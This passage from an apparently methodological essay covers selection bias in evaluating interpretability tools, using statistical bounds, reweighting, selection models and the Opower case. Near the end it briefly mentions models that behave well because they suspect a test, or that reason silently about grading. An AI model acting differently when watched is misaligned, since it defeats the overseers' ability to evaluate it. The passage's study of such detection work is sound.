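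Some follow-up cases may remain unresolved because nobody can tell whether the explanation is right. Coppock and colleagues apply worst-case bounds to these cases only. Suppose the 14 follow-up cases include 3 successes, 7 failures and 4 unclear cases. The success rate in the sample is then between 3/14 and 7/14, so the overall rate is between 39% and 59%, before allowing for the small sample size. Leaving out the 4 unclear cases would give a sample rate of 3/10 and an overall estimate of 45%, but this assumes that the unclear cases resemble the clear ones.

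Hansen and Hurwitz also worked out how large the follow-up sample should be, given the budget and the cost of each round. For some methods, investigating every excluded case costs so little that this calculation is hardly necessary. A CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the model that runs it: $0.20 for finding the behaviour, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for checking them. Karvonen and colleagues say that one check would probably be enough instead of five, and that cheaper models can investigate successfully for less than a tenth of the price. At $1.90 each, investigating all 70 excluded behaviours would cost about $133, plus the cost of running the target model and the tool under test. But if explaining each behaviour takes a person a day, as tracing some circuits does, testing a sample of 14 instead of all 70 saves 56 days of work.

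### When every test fails, or none does

The follow-up may not produce a single success. This doesn't show that the method never works on such cases. If its true success rate is *r*, the chance of no successes in *n* random tests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r* when *r* is small, the highest rate still compatible with the result is about

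*r* = 3/*n*

With no successes in 14 tests, the success rate could still be as high as 3/14, or 21%, by the statistical rule of three. The method might therefore explain up to 15 of the 70 excluded behaviours, so the overall rate would be between 24% and about 39%.

The rule also applies to a tool that never fails in testing, where it may matter more for safety. A lie detector that catches all 30 lies in a test could still miss 10% of lies of the same kind. To be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1%, researchers would need about 300 lies without a miss. They would also have to draw those lies at random from the lies they care about, so 300 planted lies, however varied, would not support the same conclusion about lies a model learned to tell in ordinary training.

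### Giving rare kinds of case more weight

A team that can't run a follow-up may be able to reweight the results it already has. If it tested one in ten cases of some kind, each tested case stands for ten. Let *πᵢ* be the chance that case *i* had of being tested, and *N* the number of cases in the target population. The estimated mean is

(1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*

where the sum covers only the tested cases. Suppose that half of the 100 behaviours involve short answers and half involve long ones, and that the team preferred short answers.

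| | Candidates | Tested | Explained | Chance of being tested | Weight of each tested case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50 | 25 | 23 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Long answers | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The raw success rate is still 24 out of 30. The reweighted estimate is (23 × 2 + 1 × 10)/100, or 56%. This estimate depends heavily on a few results, because each long case counts ten times. If the method had explained none of the five long cases instead of one, the estimate would have been 46%. If it had explained two, the estimate would have been 66%.

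Reweighting also assumes that the tested and untested cases within each group are alike. Dominitz and Manski stress that this assumption is the weak point of weighting in polls, because people who answer may differ from people of the same age and sex who don't. When nothing is known about why people don't respond, weighting can increase the bias. In the example, reweighting implies that the method would explain 32 of the 70 excluded behaviours, while the estimate from the follow-up sample was 15. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that the team picked the easier behaviours in both groups. The follow-up sample was too small to confirm the difference, since the range around its estimate extends to 33.

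The method fails when some cases had no chance of being tested. Their *πᵢ* is zero, so no tested case can represent them, whatever its weight. This is common in interpretability. Under MIB's accuracy rule, for example, GPT-2 small could never have entered the circuit track for multiple-choice questions, and reweighting the other model-task combinations can't show how well a method would do on that one.

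For such cases, *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses bounds instead of weights. The paper estimates how a new decision rule would perform from data collected under an old one, which is a different problem, but the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose that 20 of the 50 long behaviours could never have been tested, and that the five tested ones were a random sample of the other 30. Each of the five represents six behaviours. The reweighted data give 46 successes for short answers and 6 for long ones, and the 20 untestable behaviours could add between 0 and 20 successes, so the overall rate is between 52% and 72%, ignoring sampling error.

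### Modelling the choice itself

Reweighting can use only the reasons that somebody recorded. A researcher may also choose a behaviour because it looks promising, without being able to say why. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a model that tries to correct for unrecorded reasons. It treats the choice of cases and their scores as two connected processes:

a case is tested if *a* + *u* > 0

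its score is *b* + *e*

Here *a* and *b* are predictions from the recorded facts about the case, such as the length of the answer, while *u* and *e* represent everything else. If the researcher has a good eye for cases that will work, *u* and *e* tend to be high together. Among tested cases with given values of *a* and *b*, the average score is then

*b* + *c* × φ(*a*)/Φ(*a*)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, Φ is the chance of being tested, and *c* measures how strongly *u* and *e* are related. The analyst first estimates *a* from which candidates the team tested, then uses the tested scores to estimate *b* and *c* together, and finally averages *b* over the whole list.

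The ratio φ/Φ is larger for cases that seemed less likely to be chosen. It is about 0.2 for a case that had a 90% chance of being tested and about 1.2 for one that had a 30% chance. With *c* = 0.2, the model's selection term adds about 0.04 to the first case's expected score and about 0.23 to the second's. It adds more to the second because a case picked despite looking unpromising probably had some feature, not on the list, that made it suitable.

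The model assumes that *u* and *e* follow a joint normal distribution, which nobody can check for cases without scores. To avoid relying on that assumption alone, analysts look for something that affects whether a case gets tested but has no direct effect on its score. A week-long shortage of computing power might qualify, if it stopped the team from testing whatever came next on its list. Having a single-token answer would not qualify, because it makes a case both more likely to be tested and easier for many methods. Coppock and colleagues say that the assumptions behind such models are often hard to defend. Success-or-failure scores require a modified version of the model.

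Interpretability researchers don't seem to have used the statistical methods of bounds, follow-up sampling, inverse-probability weights or selection models to estimate results on excluded cases. CHIVE comes closest. It tested its tools on every claim that had reached the last stage of selection, including the 3,139 that its filters had removed for Gemma, but not on claims excluded earlier.

### A case where someone checked

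Researchers rarely find out how wrong a prediction from convenient cases was, because the excluded cases usually stay untested. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, found an exception in American energy policy. The company Opower posts reports to households that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, it had run the programme as 111 randomised trials involving 8.6 million households. Many people took the early results to show that such reports cut electricity use by about 2%.

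Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. This was a good setting for prediction because the treatment was nearly the same everywhere, each trial was randomised, and the data included household characteristics such as electric heating, house size and electricity use compared with neighbours.

The average saving at the later sites was 1.26%. A linear model based on the early households overestimated this by 0.66 percentage points, or about a half, and reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones overestimated it by 0.41 points, or about a third. In a nationwide programme, the error would have been worth between $560 million and $920 million in the first year.

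Adjusting for known differences hardly helped. The early sites had saved about 1.7% on average, close to the reweighted prediction. The linear model did worse, mainly because more of the later households had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings in the early data. Predictions for individual sites did not correlate with their later savings.

Several kinds of selection favoured the early sites. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more. Companies also tended to start with households that used a lot of electricity. Investor-owned companies often waited for proof that the programme worked, and their customers responded less. These choices were honest and reasonable, since it makes sense to begin where a programme will do the most good.

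An even earlier study tested similar comparisons, delivered by hand to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites. The estimates therefore fell two times as the programme moved beyond its most favourable cases. One might expect the same of an interpretability method that first succeeds on sentences about Mary and John.

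Ten careful replications weren't enough for Opower, because the same forces had selected all ten, and adjusting for recorded differences failed even with very good records. Both lessons apply to interpretability, but the size of the error doesn't, because the included and excluded cases differ far more than two electricity companies do. For Opower, randomised results from other sites still predicted a site's savings better than non-randomised estimates from the site itself, so Allcott doesn't conclude that researchers should give up controlled experiments to study more representative places.

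### Designing tests with less bias

Some of these problems would be easier to avoid than to correct afterwards. Researchers have proposed or tried several ways to design better tests, and the table compares five of them.

| Design | Bias it reduces | Main cost | What it can't reach | Tried on interpretability methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several ways of planting a behaviour, at matched strength | Dependence on one training recipe | Training and tuning many models | Natural behaviours | Yes |
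| Graded steps from clean to messy cases | Assuming that easy results carry over | Building and checking cases at every step | Cases messier than the last step | In part |
| Different people build and test the cases | Testers' knowledge of the answer | A second team or agent | A poor choice of cases by the builders | Yes |
| Success criteria fixed in advance | Choosing cases or thresholds to suit the result | Time and flexibility | An unrepresentative population | Yes, in a few studies |
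| Filtered and unfiltered results side by side | Exclusions during data cleaning | Testing more cases, with noisier results | Cases that never entered the data | Yes |

Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks plant each behaviour in many ways and match how often the resulting models show it, or at least report the rate. They showed that matching is feasible. Apart from some document-trained cake models, every trained version had a rate within 6 percentage points of the version with the behaviour mixed into ordinary training. They also recommend including models distilled from preference-trained teachers, which are hard test cases but take few resources to make. Averaging a method's performance over many training recipes still doesn't estimate its performance on natural behaviours, because nobody knows how much weight each recipe deserves. But if a method works on all of them,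 its success is less likely to depend on an accident of training.

Matching the behaviour isn't enough if the training damages the model. Wang and colleagues, in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked at eleven earlier works and found that all of them had measured how often the behaviour appeared, but none had fully measured general conversational ability. They propose repairing a damaged model by averaging its weights with those of the original:

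*W*(merged) = (1 − *q*) × *W*(original) + *q* × *W*(planted)

The behaviour is at full strength when *q* = 1 and gone when *q* = 0. At some value in between, a model may keep most of the behaviour and regain most of its abilities. Changing *q* takes very little work, since it needs no further training. Testers could also try a series of values to find how weak a behaviour can get before a method stops detecting it.

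Such a series is one kind of graded test, and Pando's rules of increasing depth are another. The grades need checking, since some of Pando's supposedly complex rules turned out to be simple.

Natural behaviours can be graded too. In CHIVE, a judge rated every cause from 1 (a vague statistical association) to 4 (a concrete mechanism), and the main test used only causes rated 3 or 4. The causes rated 1 or 2 account for most of the lead that the two specially trained Qwen models had over Claude Opus 4.8 on the full set of claims. On these causes, the smaller model beat Opus by 0.848 to 0.822, and the larger one by 0.852 to 0.811. On the filtered claims, neither model was clearly better than Opus, so testing only on those claims would have hidden the main advantage of this training.

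The same filter also removes different shares of the cases from different models. Together with the later checks, it left 37% of the claims for Qwen3-8B but 27% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Karvonen and colleagues say that more capable models produce fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. If that continues, a benchmark with a fixed standard of clarity will cover less and less of what new models do, and only the unfiltered results will show how much it is missing. Karvonen and colleagues released the unfiltered claims and the code for the filters, so other researchers can apply looser or stricter rules.

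Separating builders from testers keeps the testers from knowing the answer in advance. Auditing games already do this, because the investigators have to find a behaviour that somebody else planted. CHIVE also withholds each edit's effect from the model that describes the edit, so the wording can't reveal the answer. Neither precaution stops builders from choosing behaviours that suit a method they favour. To prevent that, somebody with no stake in the result would have to draw the cases at random from the candidate list.

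Researchers can also preregister their studies, which means writing down their hypotheses, cases and criteria for success before they see any results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that psychologists adopted preregistration after discovering how many of their published findings were false. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, argues that AI researchers should do the same, and says that publication venues didn't yet require it. Researchers in other fields report that preregistration leads to more stress and longer projects, but on the whole they recommend it.

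A few interpretability studies have set their criteria in advance. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), which concerns a geometric property of SAE features, fixed its analysis and the smallest effect that would count before anyone inspected the measurements. It also fixed the rules for choosing passages and features without reference to the results, and readers can check the order of events in its public record. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how to evaluate automatic explanations of neurons, fixed several decision rules after a pilot with 40 neurons. One rule required a difference of at least 0.25 between two groups, as well as a statistical test. The result fell short, so the paper lists it as "not shown", and it lists another outcome as "not resolved". Readers seldom see such results when researchers can choose their criteria afterwards.

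Preregistration makes the choice of cases visible, but it doesn't make the cases representative. As a partial remedy, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes shared guidelines under which a claim would count as confirmed only if it also passed tests on prompts unlike the ones that led to it. It acknowledges the objection that many interpretability results are hard to assess objectively, and responds that the guidelines should cover good practice in most studies instead of setting exact thresholds for every study. The proposed tests would catch explanations that fit only one template, but they couldn't be applied to behaviours for which nobody can say what counts as passing.

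### Behaviours whose cause nobody can check

Every estimation method so far, apart from bounds, needs a result for at least some cases of each kind, and for some behaviours there is no way to get one. Karvonen and colleagues mention a model that suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, and one that reasons silently about how its answer will be graded. Developers already use interpretability tools to study such behaviours in the system cards of new models, usually with warnings about how far to trust the output. CHIVE's low cost doesn't help with these behaviours, because its experiments need a prompt edit that reveals the cause.

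The effect on an overall estimate can be large. Suppose that 20 of the 100 behaviours have causes that nobody can check, and that the team tests the other 80 and explains 32. If all behaviours count equally, the overall rate is between 32% and 52%, and further testing cannot narrow this range. If each of the 20 is ten times as risky as each of the others, they carry 200 of the 280 units of weight. The rate weighted by risk is then between 32/280 and 232/280, or 11% and 83%.

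Karvonen and colleagues defend using checkable behaviours as a proxy for the excluded cases. If a tool becomes more reliable at explaining behaviours with known causes, that is some reason to trust it more on the excluded ones. They accept that the strength of this argument depends on how much the causes that prompt edits can reveal overlap with the causes that people want the tools to find.

Investigators can sometimes test a consequence of an explanation when they can't test the explanation itself. If a tool indicates that a model behaved well because it suspected a test, they can remove whatever might have made the situation look artificial and see whether the model behaves worse. Worse behavior would support the explanation but wouldn't prove it, because the edit may also have changed the task. If the behavior doesn't change, the tool may be wrong, or the investigators may have missed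 the clue the model was using.
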